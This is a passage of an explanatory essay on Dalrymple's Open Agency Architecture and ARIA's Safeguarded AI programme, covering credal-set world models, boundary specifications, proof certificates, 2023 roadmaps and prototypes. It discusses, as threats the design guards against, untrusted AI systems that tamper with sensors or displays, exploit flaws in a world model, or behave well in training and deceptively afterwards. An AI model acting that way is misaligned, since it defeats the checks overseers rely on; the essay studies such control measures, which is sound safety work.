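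Dalrymple claimed that if any hypothesis failed, people would notice before deployment, so the plan would end in "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is reasonable for the checker, because if it can't find a proof, there is no certificate and nobody deploys the policy. The claim is weaker for the world model, because a faulty model can still produce a valid certificate.

### Boundaries as a safety specification

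Dalrymple didn't try to write down everything humans value. He looked for a property, which he called Q, somewhere between a complete moral theory and the barest minimum:

every principle humanity would endorse on ideal reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ nobody kills everyone.

A world that satisfied all of humanity's considered principles would satisfy Q, and a world that satisfied Q would at least contain living people. Satisfying all those principles is a far stronger requirement than containing living people, so Dalrymple thought some fairly simple property probably lay between the two. He was optimistic because Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, two alignment researchers, had recently made progress on a mathematical account of *boundaries*. Living things, from cells to countries, separate an inside from an outside, and on this account many of the worst things one party can do to another involve breaking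 through that boundary.

According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple proposed to express most safety requirements as violations of *Markov blankets*. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens the inside of something from everything else. With I for the inside, B for the blanket and E for the environment:

P(I | B, E) = P(I | B).

Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside from facts about the environment. For a house, the blanket might be the walls, doors and pipes, and rain affects the living room only through them. If a river breaks through a wall, that description of the boundary no longer works. A specification could give the house a score of 0 while its boundary is intact and a negative score when floodwater gets in.

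Kolly and Segerie quote an example that shows what such a specification omits. Dalrymple thought that boundaries could make sure people don't die of violence or pandemics, but probably not cancer, because cancer happens inside a person's boundary. A system that entered people's bodies to cure it would violate the boundary it was meant to respect. He accepted this limit because the system only has to prevent a catastrophe, and people would go on treating cancer themselves.

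Some boundary crossings are welcome, as when a surgeon cuts through a patient's skin with permission, so a usable specification needs an account of consent. Persuasion is a harder case. If a very persuasive chatbot were the chosen defence, the specification would have to determine when changing someone's mind counts as violating that person's boundary. The short post offers no formula for either case.

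Dalrymple made one exception for the period just after deployment, when the system would still be building its infrastructure: the score would count only the difference made by the system's own actions. A requirement to prevent every murder from the first day would rule out every policy, because none could meet it.

### The types

Dalrymple's diagram gave each part a *type*, which specifies its inputs and outputs. Kolly and Segerie explain the types in standard reinforcement learning terms. S is the set of possible states of the world, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. ΔX is the set of probability distributions over X, and P꜀ΔX is the set of convex sets of such distributions, called credal sets.

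| Part | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Observation function | which part of the state the instruments show | o : S → O |
| Transition model | a state and an action lead to a credal set over the next state | t : S × A → P꜀ΔS |
| Trajectory | a finite sequence of states and actions | τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ) |
| Desideratum | a score for a trajectory, with 0 as the best | d(τ) ∈ (−∞, 0] |
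| Policy | past observations and actions lead to probabilities for the next action | π : (O × A)* × O → ΔA |
| Certificate | a proof that the policy meets each desideratum with high enough probability | P(d(τ) ≥ −δ) ≥ 1 − ε for every allowed P |

In the certificate, δ is how far a score may fall below 0, and ε is how much risk the parties accept. The asterisk in the policy's type means that the policy may use the whole history, so a gate controller can respond to the past week's rain as well as the present water level. The world model uses credal sets because people are unsure how the river behaves, but the policy uses ordinary probabilities because people know exactly how it randomizes its actions.

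The desiderata score states rather than the observations the policy receives. If a policy wedged the river gauge at a low reading while the town flooded, it would still fail the check, because the trajectory contains the real water level. Dalrymple relied on this to rule out physical tampering with sensors, but it works only if the world model includes the ways of tampering.

### Two flood plans and a missing model

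Suppose planners offer the town two policies. Plan A keeps the river between high embankments, which work well until a storm overtops them. Plan B lets the river spill into meadows upstream, which lowers the water in any storm but leaves a few low streets somewhat exposed. The three hydrologists disagree about future storms, so the world model contains three admissible versions. The parties have agreed that the chance of the town flooding over ten years must not exceed 5 per cent under any version.

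| Version of the model | Flood risk, plan A | Flood risk, plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Storms as in past records | 1% | 3% |
| Somewhat heavier storms | 2% | 3% |
| Much heavier storms | 6% | 4% |
| Equal-weight average | 3% | 3.33% |
| Worst case | 6% | 4% |

A planner who averages the three versions would choose A, because its average is 3 per cent and B's is 3.33. Dalrymple's checker accepts B but rejects A, because A's figure in the version with much heavier storms is 6 per cent, above the limit of 5. Averaging would put A over the limit only if the planner were very sure of those storms. With the rest of the weight on the past records, the much heavier storms would need a weight above 80 per cent, since 1 + 5w > 5 only when w > 0.8.

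If storms stay as they were, the rule leaves the town with three times the flood risk it would have had under A. A credal set protects people against being wrong about the weights, but it gives them a worse result whenever the gentler models are right.

Credal sets predate Dalrymple's proposal. In a footnote, he described them as a conservative extension of Bayesian probability with the main virtue of interval arithmetic, which is carrying a range through a calculation instead of a single number. He noted that people had rediscovered variants many times under names such as "imprecise probability" and "robust Bayes". Credal sets suit what economists call Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple also valued the mathematics because it combines such uncertainty with ordinary chance step by step and connects to existing model-checking methods.

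Dalrymple deliberately left out the more ambitious parts of infra-Bayesian theory, including *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an attempt to describe an agent as part of the physical world and to express everything the agent values as computations. He thought something like this might be necessary in the long run, but he feared that using it in a stopgap would produce policies that pursue consequences without limits and have too much information about their own situation. He preferred a fixed boundary between the policy and the world it acts on.

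All three versions assume that the meadows drain between storms, and none of the hydrologists considered that they might not. If two storms arrive in one week, the meadows are still full when the second one comes, and plan B's flood risk over the decade rises to 10 per cent. The certificate for B is still mathematically correct, because B stays within 5 per cent in every version in the model. The town floods anyway because none of those versions describes how the real river behaves.

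If the set had included the wet-meadow version, both plans would have failed and the planners would have had to find another. The modellers that search for astonishing events wouldn't have helped. They generate only events that the current model allows, so they can reveal that it permits something impossible but not that it excludes something possible. To find a possibility the model excludes, the town depends on old flood records, the imagination of its reviewers, or a hydrologist from another valley who has seen it happen. Kolly and Segerie accept that infra-Bayesian methods deal only with uncertainties people have thought of.

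A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation found the same problem in computer security. The commenter imagined a specification requiring that a screen always show which programs are running, and asked whether the world model would have to include every flaw that might let an AI system tamper with the screen. Many such flaws are unknown even to the software's makers. The alternative would be a cautious model that reports a possible flaw whenever the AI does something outside a short list of well-understood actions.

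A model of the river could also be cautious. For any week wetter than those on record, it might allow for every outcome from no flood to a disaster. But each added possibility makes the worst case worse, and eventually no plan passes. The town then has a sound guarantee that supports only doing nothing, and the river rises as before.

### Objections and replies

Dalrymple had announced that he would start the comment section himself with likely questions and answers, and much of the useful explanation is there.

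One commenter thought the proposal was far too ambitious. Nobody has ever steered any world, the commenter wrote, so people should begin with simulated worlds much simpler than this one. There they could try out new systems of government such as futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. Dalrymple agreed and suggested that forecasters could write extremely simple models of how actions lead to outcomes, after which a wider group could state how much they value each outcome. This project was much smaller than the one in the post and didn't require near-AGI.

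Another commenter, whose own proposal would train AI agents in simulations based on video-game technology, doubted that there was time for formal verification. They would have been surprised if AI had not surpassed humans within five years, and worried that even their own, quicker proposal would take too long. Unlike a purely scientific project, Dalrymple's plan is open to this objection, because being late counts as failure under his own hypothesis about model checking.

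Someone also asked why people should write formal specifications at all. The questioner argued that nobody has one already in mind and that people are bad at evaluating formal statements only a few hundred lines long. On this view, people would have to judge the specification informally, so they could instead judge the plan informally and skip the specification. Dalrymple replied that informal judgement is buggy and inconsistent, both between people and within one person, and that people are even worse at judging plans than outcomes. He compared specifications to laws, arguing that written prohibitions on definitely bad things have historically reduced those things without capturing all of morality.

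On the specification's length, Dalrymple pointed to Google's billions of lines of code, each reviewed by at least three people. The comparison supports him only in part, because programmers can run their code, see it fail and correct it, while some errors in a specification for planetary infrastructure might leave no chance for correction. He also hoped that the best formal descriptions of important concepts would be surprisingly short, which is possible but far from established.

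Dalrymple also addressed the related problem of policies that behave well in training and badly afterwards. Researchers have many names and explanations for this, including inner misalignment and deceptive alignment. Dalrymple argued that model checking works regardless of which explanation is correct, because it covers the entire neural network and rules out the bad behaviour whatever the cause. This advantage remains if the specification is only roughly right, but not where the world model is wrong.

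The oldest objection is that a proof about a model cannot establish anything about the real world. People had raised it against Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long argued for "provably beneficial" AI, and Dalrymple had once made it himself. By December 2022 he agreed with Russell that people could plausibly get good enough models, though he thought it would probably take credal sets, which Russell's published proposals didn't use. Russell's methods have an AI system infer what people want from their behavior, whereas Dalrymple preferred to ask them in words and write the answers in a form they could read, because he believed that surviving the present period requires specifying very little of human values.

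His answer changes the question from whether proofs can apply to reality to how accurate a world model has to be. Engineers rely on approximate calculations about bridges, but nobody is searching for loads that exploit the errors in those calculations. A planner trained inside a world model is rewarded for whatever works there, including plans that exploit the model's mistakes. Credal sets reduce this danger because such a plan has to work in every version of the model at once. A plan can still exploit a mistake that all versions share, such as the draining meadows.

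One commenter suspected that such proposals hid the part that can have large effects on the world by shifting it from one component to another, and expected the risky new understanding to arise while AI systems built the world model. Dalrymple replied that modelling would mostly consolidate existing science, and that only the engineering would need superhuman ingenuity. He conceded that unaided humans would struggle to formalise even existing science. The modellers close to AGI that Kolly and Segerie describe follow from this concession, and they make the commenter's worry harder to dismiss.

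Soares, whose criticism of AI services Dalrymple had quoted in the thread, restated one part of the plan in his own words in a comment on Dalrymple's post. He used a standard puzzle from alignment research as the goal, in which the AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and have no other large effect on the world. The thread also includes GPT-3.5's imitation of Soares, which is enthusiastic about the plan but isn't evidence of his opinion.

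In Dalrymple's proposal, humans make an enormous effort to build a readable world model, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. They interpret it cautiously, as a convex set of models that they hope contains one close to reality. They can then state mathematically that, with fairly high probability in all the models at once, a policy results in two strawberries on the plate and nothing else of importance happening. A capable but untrusted system searches for a policy and a proof that the statement holds for it.

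Soares thought the hard part was choosing the convex set of models. It has to be broad enough that, for any trick a hostile AI might try, some model in the set exposes the trick and the proof fails, but narrow enough that ordinary policies pass. If the models allowed every physically possible fluke, such as heat in the air gathering to burn the strawberries, no policy could give any guarantee. He said he was restating the idea, not defending it. He noted that finding a policy that passes might be as hard as building and aligning an AGI, and that a system able to find one could also look for weaknesses in the statement.

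For that reason he asked for the minimal toy example. He wrote that it should clearly show that the only policies that pass are doing a new, milder kind of optimisation. They would neither keep searching for something better nor stop at the first option that is good enough.

The two flood plans don't meet this request because they show how a worst-case limit selects from a prewritten list, and neither was designed to get around the limit. Soares's example would need a simulated river and a planner free to search for any policy, including one that wedges the gauge or moves the town. The set of models would have to rule out every such trick while still allowing an honest policy to pass. According to Soares, Dalrymple had this example on his list of things to demonstrate.

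## The prototypes planned in 2023 and what became of them

Two documents in the spring of 2023 described how to start building the OAA. Kolly and Segerie's April explanation included a roadmap, largely in Dalrymple's own words, with dates running to 2029. Three weeks later the AI Objectives Institute, an organisation that wants the public to have a say in the goals AI serves, published a plan for a much smaller version that could help committees divide money. Dalrymple and Segerie contributed to both documents.

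### Six years, starting with internships

| Stage | Date | Aim | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Early research | third quarter of 2023 | academic work and proofs of concept | interns for a handful of small projects |
| 2. Industry projects | fourth quarter of 2023 | first projects inside AI companies | early results, and tasks that suit companies with a lot of computing power |
| 3. Lab commitments | late 2024 or 2025, and 2028 at the latest | a formal agreement among AI companies to invest more in the OAA | credibility, a manifesto with famous signatories, introductions to chief executives, a finished bargaining mechanism |
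| 4. International consortium | by 2029 | building the OAA | planning from 2024 |

Kolly and Segerie said this was the schedule if everything went as fast as possible. They published on 19 April, which left a little over five months for the first stage. One commenter thought the simulation would take closer to 60 years than six. Another, who had spent more than 20 hours discussing the plan with Dalrymple, hoped it could become a credible alternative to ever larger language models within a couple of years. This second commenter put the chance of that at 10 to 20 per cent but promised to work on it anyway.

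The schedule depended on the small projects because companies would want to see results before starting their own. The third stage, which the roadmap calls the critical one, required the companies to find the whole approach credible.

### Getting language models to write world models

PRISM is a program for checking models that involve chance, and also the language for writing them. A PRISM model of a pump might have three states: sound, worn and broken. If each week a sound pump becomes worn with probability 0.02 and a worn pump breaks with probability 0.1, PRISM can calculate that a pump that starts sound has about a 56 per cent chance of breaking within 52 weeks.

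A world model for the OAA would need an enormous number of such pieces, so Dalrymple wanted language models to write them. He suggested a training method called *backward distillation*, in which a language model first summarises finished models in plain English. The developers then train the language model to do the reverse and produce each formal model from its summary. This is clever because summarising a model is easier than writing one, and the formal models used in training already run. Kolly and Segerie suggested taking the finished models from a contest for model-checking programs.

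The weakness is in the summaries. "A pump wears out and may then break" leaves out both probabilities, so a language model working from it has to guess them. If it guesses 0.01 for wear instead of 0.02, the chance of a breakdown within the year falls from 56 per cent to 34 per cent, even though the file is still valid PRISM and the calculation is correct. The Institute acknowledged in its roadmap that getting the numbers right was a serious difficulty in turning ordinary language into probabilistic programs.

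### Replacing a solver's hand-written rules

A model checker that works by branch and bound must repeatedly choose which group of cases to split next. In existing programs such as Storm and PRISM, experts have written the rules for these choices by hand. Dalrymple wanted to find out whether a language model could choose better than the hand-written rules. Kolly and Segerie drew hope from recent progress with branch and bound, which by their account had raised the size of the networks that the best methods could verify from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022.

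The roadmap gives five steps:

1. Programmers add commands to a solver so that it prints what its hand-written rules recommend at each point.
2. They run it on many problems, including simple video games that COOL-MC can translate for a model checker, and record the choices.
3. They train a language model to imitate those choices.
4. They put the language model in place of the rules.
5. They continue the training by trial and error, with a reward for each solved problem that shrinks the longer the solution takes.

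In the last step, if the reward shrinks by 1 per cent every second, a proof found in ten seconds earns about 0.90 (0.99¹⁰) and one found in a hundred seconds earns about 0.37. The language model therefore learns to find proofs quickly, and its bad choices still only make the search slower.

The likely obstacle is speed. A hand-written rule can run thousands of times while a language model produces one answer, so the model has to avoid many wasted splits to save time overall. But anyone could have measured this with existing software. The project had a baseline to beat, a supply of test problems and an obvious score, which makes it the best-defined item on the roadmap. Kolly and Segerie also listed it under both of the first two stages.

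### A common language for models

The most mathematical project was to design the single language the world model would need to describe both continuous change and step-by-step processes. Dalrymple wanted the language to combine models, even when they described the same events at different levels of detail, and to allow credal sets throughout. He was looking to category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures map onto one another, for a way to do this.

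One of the proposed internships shows the sort of problem involved. Write P₁ for the rule that gives the chances of each state after one week. For whole numbers of weeks, people only have to repeat the rule. A model in continuous time needs a rule Pₜ for every length of time, and the rules have to fit together:

Pₛ₊ₜ = Pₛ followed by Pₜ.

The half-week rule, applied twice, must therefore give the weekly rule, but sometimes no half-week rule can do this. For example, a valve might always be open one week and shut the next. The matrix for its weekly rule has determinant −1. A half-week rule for the same two states would need a determinant whose square is −1, which is impossible for a real number. Connecting the valve to a smooth model of water pressure therefore requires adding more states or describing the valve differently. The intern would have studied how much of the theory of step-by-step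 processes carries over to continuous time.

Kolly and Segerie thought researchers should make progress on this common language and on infra-Bayesian software, which did not yet exist, before working in depth on the rest of the plan. Work on both could start immediately because they were separate enough from the rest. A commenter was wary of a new programming language because it would start with many bugs and no libraries, and guessed that even a popular one would need about five years to mature.

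A related project was a version control system for world models, in which each change would be small enough for a single expert to understand completely. Almost two years later, in a February 2025 call for proposals, Dalrymple was looking for software developers to build it.

To address the lack of infra-Bayesian software, the roadmap proposed a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", named after the Nintendo game. Researchers would then apply the same framework to smart grids, electricity networks that use software to match supply and demand. Kolly and Segerie described the project in a couple of sentences and gave no specification. One reader found a game less interesting than a version that could offer probabilistic guarantees for AutoGPT, a program that was then letting GPT-4 pursue goals in a loop. The reader argued that such a version was more likely to catch on because people could use it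 immediately.

### The Institute's smaller version

In the Institute's *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*, Turan, Collins and colleagues proposed a minimal version that institutions could use soon, without waiting for near-AGI. Institutions would use it for participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money, and for allocating grants. Turan, Collins and colleagues warned that some AI companies might find the OAA's alignment tax too heavy unless all the major ones committed to accepting it. They wanted to win the companies over by showing that the approach was feasible, and they hoped a simple version that worked end to end would attract collaborators.

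They also wanted the project to be open source, except for any frontier AI capabilities it came to need. But when a reader asked about the full OAA, Kolly said its formal models probably shouldn't be public unless training an AI system in the simulation cost more than any other group could afford. This disagreement hardly matters for a budgeting tool.

Take a town with £1m to divide between a clinic, a bus route and a park. The town first needs an *option space*, a formal description of everything it could decide. With X for the set of proposals, b for the budget and f(i) for the money that goes to proposal i, the options are all the ways of choosing f such that:

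f(i) ≥ 0 for every i in X, and Σ f(i) ≤ b.

Turan and colleagues wanted a language model to turn an ordinary description of the decision into code for CVXPY, a Python library for optimisation problems. They planned to show GPT-4 a few hand-written examples and have it generate more, which they would correct. They would then train a cheaper model on the collection. If that proved too hard, software could match the decision to a template, such as "resource allocation" or "simple choice", and the language model would only fill in the blanks.

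Experts then forecast the outcomes of each option. In the simplest version, a council of experts writes down what it thinks will happen. A better interface might offer a series of bets. If an expert would bet at even odds that the clinic will treat more than 5,000 patients a year, but not that it will treat more than 8,000, those answers narrow the estimate without the expert having to name a number. Later versions could turn the forecasts into a probabilistic model that software can run.

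Next, the system asks residents which features of the decision they care about and proposes a measure for each. If someone answers "fairness", it might suggest the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Every feature starts with equal weight, and residents move sliders until the ranking of possible budgets looks right to them.

The serious drawback of this simplest way of collecting preferences is that residents score the budgets themselves, so the calculation doesn't use the experts' forecasts. Turan and colleagues acknowledge this, describing it as treating the world model as the identity function, which returns whatever goes into it. A resident who likes clinics will give high marks to a budget with a large sum for the clinic, even if every expert expects it to stand empty because of a lack of nurses. The method therefore relies on residents' judgments of plans, although Dalrymple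 had defended formal specifications on the ground that people judge plans even worse than they judge outcomes.

### How the bargaining works

The last step turns conflicting preferences into one decision. The Institute's roadmap recommends *Nash bargaining*, which starts from a fallback, the outcome each side can expect if they don't agree. For each option, the method multiplies together every side's gain over the fallback, then picks the option with the largest product.

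Suppose the town has narrowed its options to three plans. A patients' group and a commuters' group score them from 0 to 10:

| Plan | Patients | Commuters |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything for the clinic | 10 | 0 |
| B: everything for the bus route | 0 | 10 |
| C: half for each | 7 | 7 |

Dalrymple's fallback was a *random dictator*, which means choosing one party by lot to decide alone. The patients would choose A and the commuters B, and each group has an even chance of being drawn, so each can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

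Under plan C, each group gains 7 − 5 = 2 over the fallback, and the product is 2 × 2 = 4. Plan A gives the patients a gain of 5 but leaves the commuters 5 worse off, so the commuters would prefer the draw. Plan B favors the commuters at the patients' expense, so the patients would prefer the draw.

A lottery between plans is also an option. If the town picks A with probability q and C otherwise, the product of gains is:

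(2 + 3q)(2 − 7q) = 4 − 8q − 21q².

This is below 4 for any q above zero, and the same holds for lotteries between B and C. A lottery between A and B can at best equal the fallback. Plan C therefore wins outright.

Lotteries matter when the compromise favours one party much more than the other. Suppose C is worth 9 to the patients and 5.5 to the commuters. On its own it has a product of 4 × 0.5 = 2. A lottery that picks C five times out of six and B once is worth 7.5 to the patients and 6.25 to the commuters. Its product is 2.5 × 1.25, or about 3.1, so the solver would choose the lottery. For this reason, Turan and colleagues suggest two rounds of calculation when the town can't blend its plans smoothly. The software first lists every plan that nobody can improve for one party without making it worse for another, then works out the best probability for each.

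Under this method, nobody gains by inflating all their scores. If the patients multiplied theirs by a hundred, every product would be a hundred times larger and the same plan would win. But they can gain by understating the value of the compromise, C. If they claim it is worth only 4 to them, the best product comes from a lottery that picks A about 23 per cent of the time and C otherwise. By the true scores, this lottery raises the patients' result from 7 to about 7.7 and lowers the commuters' from 7 to 5.4. A town that used the tool would need another way to keep people honest.

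### The missing check

Turan and colleagues limited most of their projects to the early parts of the OAA, agenda setting and modelling, and left simulation and model checking to others. Their simplest version could divide a budget without a specification or a proof, so it would fall short of a working prototype on the four-level scale.

One project in their roadmap would have closed much of this gap by applying a verified form of reinforcement learning to recurring decisions, such as quarterly grants. The proposed algorithm trains a policy together with a proof that the policy will probably reach a goal without passing through a forbidden state. For a grant fund, the goal might be to finish the year's programme, and the forbidden state might be running out of money.

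The proof takes the form of a function V that gives every state a danger score of zero or more. To guarantee success with probability at least p, the score has to meet three conditions:

- V is at most 1 at the start.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every forbidden state.
- Until the fund reaches its goal or the score gets that high, each step lowers V on average by at least some fixed amount.

With p = 0.95, the forbidden states have to score at least 20. A score that starts at 1 and tends to fall has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever climbing to 20, which gives the guarantee. Since the score can't go below zero, it can't keep falling forever, so the fund must eventually either reach its goal or hit the limit.

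Researchers had designed the algorithm for tasks such as balancing a pole, and it is harder to apply to grants. The checker tests V at a grid of points and needs a bound on how much could change between them. A rule such as "fund every proposal that scores above 7" makes the outcome jump at 7, so the guarantee does not hold there unless someone smooths the rule first. Turan and colleagues listed this as an open problem.

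### What people had running

The Institute's roadmap mentions two pieces of working software. Dalrymple had written code for Nash bargaining between two parties. He had also spent a few days with three colleagues on *discretisation*. Expert forecasts usually cover a continuous range, such as 3,000 to 9,000 patients, but PRISM needs a finite list of states, so the range has to be cut into pieces. With ten pieces per variable, six variables give a million states and 12 give a trillion. The group tried to get a standard training algorithm to learn where to make the cuts, and the roadmap calls the first results promising "in low dimensions", meaning with few variables. But the number of states becomes unmanageable with many variables, so those results give little indication of whether the method would work for a realistic model.

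Both are at level 2, component code. The bargaining program can choose between plans once somebody has scored them, and the experiments dealt with one step in preparing a world model.

It's unclear how much further the Institute got. Segerie, who had contributed to its roadmap, later thought people there had tried something, but he didn't know of anything public. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* page lists a later project by Turan at the forecasting company Metaculus, called "Self-operating Calculations of Risk for Yielding Accurate Insights". From its title, the project sounds closest to the roadmap's forecasting step.

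The Gaia Network's designers proposed it in December 2023 as an easier way to reach the OAA's goals. They complained that the Institute's roadmap was only slightly less demanding than the original. They compared their network to the web, with models of particular things in place of pages. A farm, a river and a bank could each have a model, which would learn from local data and exchange results with neighbouring models. Rival models of the same farm could coexist, and users would favour those that predicted best.

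Dalrymple's design separates modelling from action so that people can inspect the model before anything happens. In the Gaia Network, the software that models a farm also recommends what to do there, and the harvest soon shows whether it was right. The network's designers expected these short loops to expose bad models, and they were willing to use ordinary Bayesian probability until infra-Bayesian software existed. Learning from mistakes is sensible in farming, where a mistake can ruin a season. It helps much less against the disaster Dalrymple had in mind, because people can't wait for that to happen and then learn from it.

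The designers had already built a demonstration, called Fangorn, in the first half of 2023. Each Fangorn node covered one piece of land. It picked a suitable model, estimated its parameters from farmers' reports and satellite data, and predicted the condition of the land. Where the model allowed, it also recommended actions. The team worked with a conservation organisation in Colombia and used GPT-4 to help turn scientific papers and experts' knowledge into code. Dalrymple hoped language models would do similar work on a far larger scale.

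Fangorn combined a world model with recommendations, which put it ahead of anything in the Institute's roadmap. But nobody had to write a specification for the land, and no program checked the recommendations against one, so it also belongs at level 2. It lacked some crucial parts of the Gaia design, and the team said it didn't have the money to turn the demonstration into a product. People could request the source code, but the team hadn't published it.

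### Segerie's audit

Segerie reassessed the April roadmap around the turn of 2025, when LessWrong was reviewing its posts from 2023. He said, as an informal personal opinion, that the non-technical work was on track but the technical work wasn't.

| First project | Segerie's verdict |
|---|---|
| Common language for world models | in progress at ARIA, with a large team of mathematicians |
| Better heuristics for the solver | not done |
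| Infra-Bayesian Super Mario, then smart grids | not done |
| Language models that write PRISM | more or less here already, and not worth much further effort |

The PRISM verdict is a success of a kind, though it is due to general progress in language models. The solver project's failure is more informative, because the project needed no new mathematics and had a clear measure of success.

Segerie thought ARIA's funding had made the second stage pointless and had taken Dalrymple almost directly to the third. He cited the millions of pounds, the manifesto, and the involvement of Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers. This overstates the progress, because the third stage called for AI companies to agree among themselves to invest more in the OAA, and a grant from a British public agency doesn't commit any company to do that.

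He was still excited about the plan, but he did not recommend more "safe by design" research to policymakers, mainly because of the lack of prototypes. He thought the plan might survive in a weaker form, in which developers give up formal verification and build AI systems from readable code using ordinary software engineering.

The reviewer who doubted that anyone could build a provably safe robot factory this way also wanted prototypes. As far as the reviewer knew, most of the technical work so far had gone into mathematical foundations. The reviewer expected small prototypes aimed at the main points of disagreement to fail, and so wanted people to try them early. Any of Dalrymple's supporters who expected the prototypes to work had just as much reason to try them, because success would surprise a lot of people.

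### What was infra-Bayesian Super Mario?

Segerie reasoned that if Super Mario was simple, somebody should have built it by then, and if it wasn't, trying to build it would have shown that. A reply to his audit raised another possibility, that nobody knew what the project was. The commenter, who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Vanessa Kosoy for half a year, had no idea what the phrase could mean. According to the commenter, Kosoy couldn't guess either when asked at the time of the original post, even though Kolly and Segerie had thanked her in it for her comments. The commenter found it worrying that the one part of the plan they knew something about seemed to be nonsense.

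That judgement is too harsh, but the confusion is understandable. The program contains all of the original game's fixed rules, so a planner with access to it has nothing to be uncertain about. A credal set becomes useful only if the designer hides or changes something. For instance, the floor might be slippery to an unknown degree, so that each jump over a pit succeeds with a probability between 0.90 and 0.99. Over three pits, the worst-case chance of success is 0.90³, or about 73 per cent. If a tunnel under the pits gets Mario through 85 per cent of the time, and the specification requires at least 80, a checker should reject the jumps and accept the tunnel.

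Even this small version leaves open whether the floor is equally slippery everywhere, and the answer changes what the prototype would test. If it is, Mario can practise on solid ground and learn whether the jumps are safe. Researchers would then be testing whether an agent can learn when its starting beliefs are a credal set, which is close to what Kosoy studies. If the slipperiness may change from one pit to the next, Mario can't learn this from practice, and researchers would be testing worst-case planning and model checking, which is closer to what Dalrymple needed. Kolly and Segerie's short description fits either version, so an intern would have had to ask which one they meant.

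Another commenter guessed that the phrase referred to a small simulation of the whole gatekeeper design inside a video game, and thought ARIA had skipped that step in favour of real machinery and infrastructure. ARIA's *Funded projects* page does list energy networks, the roadmap's second test case, among the applications it wanted. In January 2025, ARIA's *Opportunity Seeds* (2025) offered up to £500,000 each for research ideas. One suggestion was a largely self-contained prototype of the Safeguarded AI workflow, in gradually harder environments such as Atari games. This request is easier to act on than the one from 2023 because it specifies the workflow to build and doesn't require infra-Bayesian methods. ARIA lists 15 projects funded through this call, including Kosoy's own research, but none of their titles mentions a game.

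## How ARIA turned parts of the design into a funded programme, 2023–2024

In 2023, the year of the two roadmaps, the UK opened ARIA, an agency that could fund research of this kind. It was inspired by DARPA, the US defence research agency. An Act of Parliament created ARIA, and the government's science department funds it (Lewin, 2025, *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*). ARIA had £800m to spend over five years, according to TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

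ARIA gives much of the control over this money to *programme directors*, scientists and engineers who each design and lead a programme. In the first round, the opening question on the application form was what the applicant would do with up to £50m. Nearly 400 people applied and ARIA chose eight, naming them on 11 September 2023 in *Introducing our Programme Directors*. Dalrymple, most recently a research fellow in AI safety at Oxford, was one of them.

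A director first publishes an *opportunity space*, a short account of an area where a breakthrough looks possible, and collects comments on it. The director then writes a *programme thesis*, which sets out objectives and an approach, and asks ARIA to approve a budget. Researchers apply through a series of funding calls. The director leads the review and selection of projects, according to ARIA's *How we're working*. ARIA doesn't keep the intellectual property and usually doesn't ask applicants to find matching funds.

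The arrangement suited an unfinished design because Dalrymple could change the plan as he learned more. But it also let him decide which research would test the approach he had invented.

### From three beliefs to £59m

ARIA calls Dalrymple's opportunity space "Mathematics for Safe AI". The document itself, which has a 2023 copyright date, is Dalrymple (2024), *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI*. He gave three beliefs in it:

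1. Future AI could transform or threaten civilisation, so people need new ways to certify that AI systems acting in the physical world will do good and avoid harm.
2. Tests won't be reliable enough, because AI may exploit situations that no human has experienced or understands. Mathematical proof is a promising alternative that few people have explored.
3. People will eventually be able to build models that humans can audit and that cover everything physical and social on which human flourishing depends.

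The third belief is the OAA's world-scale model, with no date given beyond "eventually". To show how little work was under way, Dalrymple reported that fewer than 0.4 per cent of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned keywords related to proof or similar formal methods. His reading list included Kolly and Segerie's explanation of the OAA, COOL-MC, and research on the kind of proof that the AI Objectives Institute had wanted for grant funds.

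The programme held its first workshop in December 2023, and version 1.0 of the thesis followed in February 2024. Dalrymple had planned to leave the funding call on applications until last, but in response to readers' comments he moved it to second place in version 1.1 so that future users could influence the tools.

The programme launched on 11 April 2024, less than 16 months after Dalrymple's forum post. In *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), ARIA promised £59m over four years. The first call, for mathematical theory, offered up to £3.5m in the first year, and ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards. Applicants were due to hear the results on 10 July 2024.

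### The gatekeeper, step by step

Dalrymple's thesis begins with what he considered wrong with existing safety tests. In an evaluation, testers put a limited set of questions to an AI model and count the unsafe answers. Users may ask something else, or build the model into a larger program that calls it many times. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, but they can't try everything. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of this form instead:

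P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p for every starting condition C in the set I.

The set I can be infinite. His workflow for getting such a guarantee has five steps, shown here for an electricity grid:

1. AI systems read scientific papers and data and propose additions to a model of the grid. Engineers review each addition.
2. The people affected discuss risks and benefits, and an AI system helps turn their conclusions into a specification.
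3. A training process produces a controller that decides, for example, when batteries charge.
4. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model.
5. A small, verified program checks the proof. If it is valid, the operator may deploy the controller.

In his diagram, Dalrymple limits the AI systems in the first two steps to roughly human ability but allows strongly superhuman systems in the next two. As in the OAA, people have to understand the model, and a program checks the result.

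The thesis gives an example of a specification:

P(the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

Suppose engineers simulate a million equally likely winters. In 300 of them someone is harmed under the new controller, but in 250 of those the same people would have been harmed anyway. Only the other 50 winters count, and 50 in a million is 0.00005, which is within the limit. Rescues don't offset harm, so a controller that saved people in 5,000 winters but harmed someone else in 200 would fail, because 200 in a million is 0.0002, which is over the limit.

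The result also depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means that nobody balances the grid, every simulated winter has blackouts, and almost any harm the controller does would have happened anyway. The engineers would have to define it themselves as leaving the present operators in charge, because a proof checker can't be used to choose the definition.

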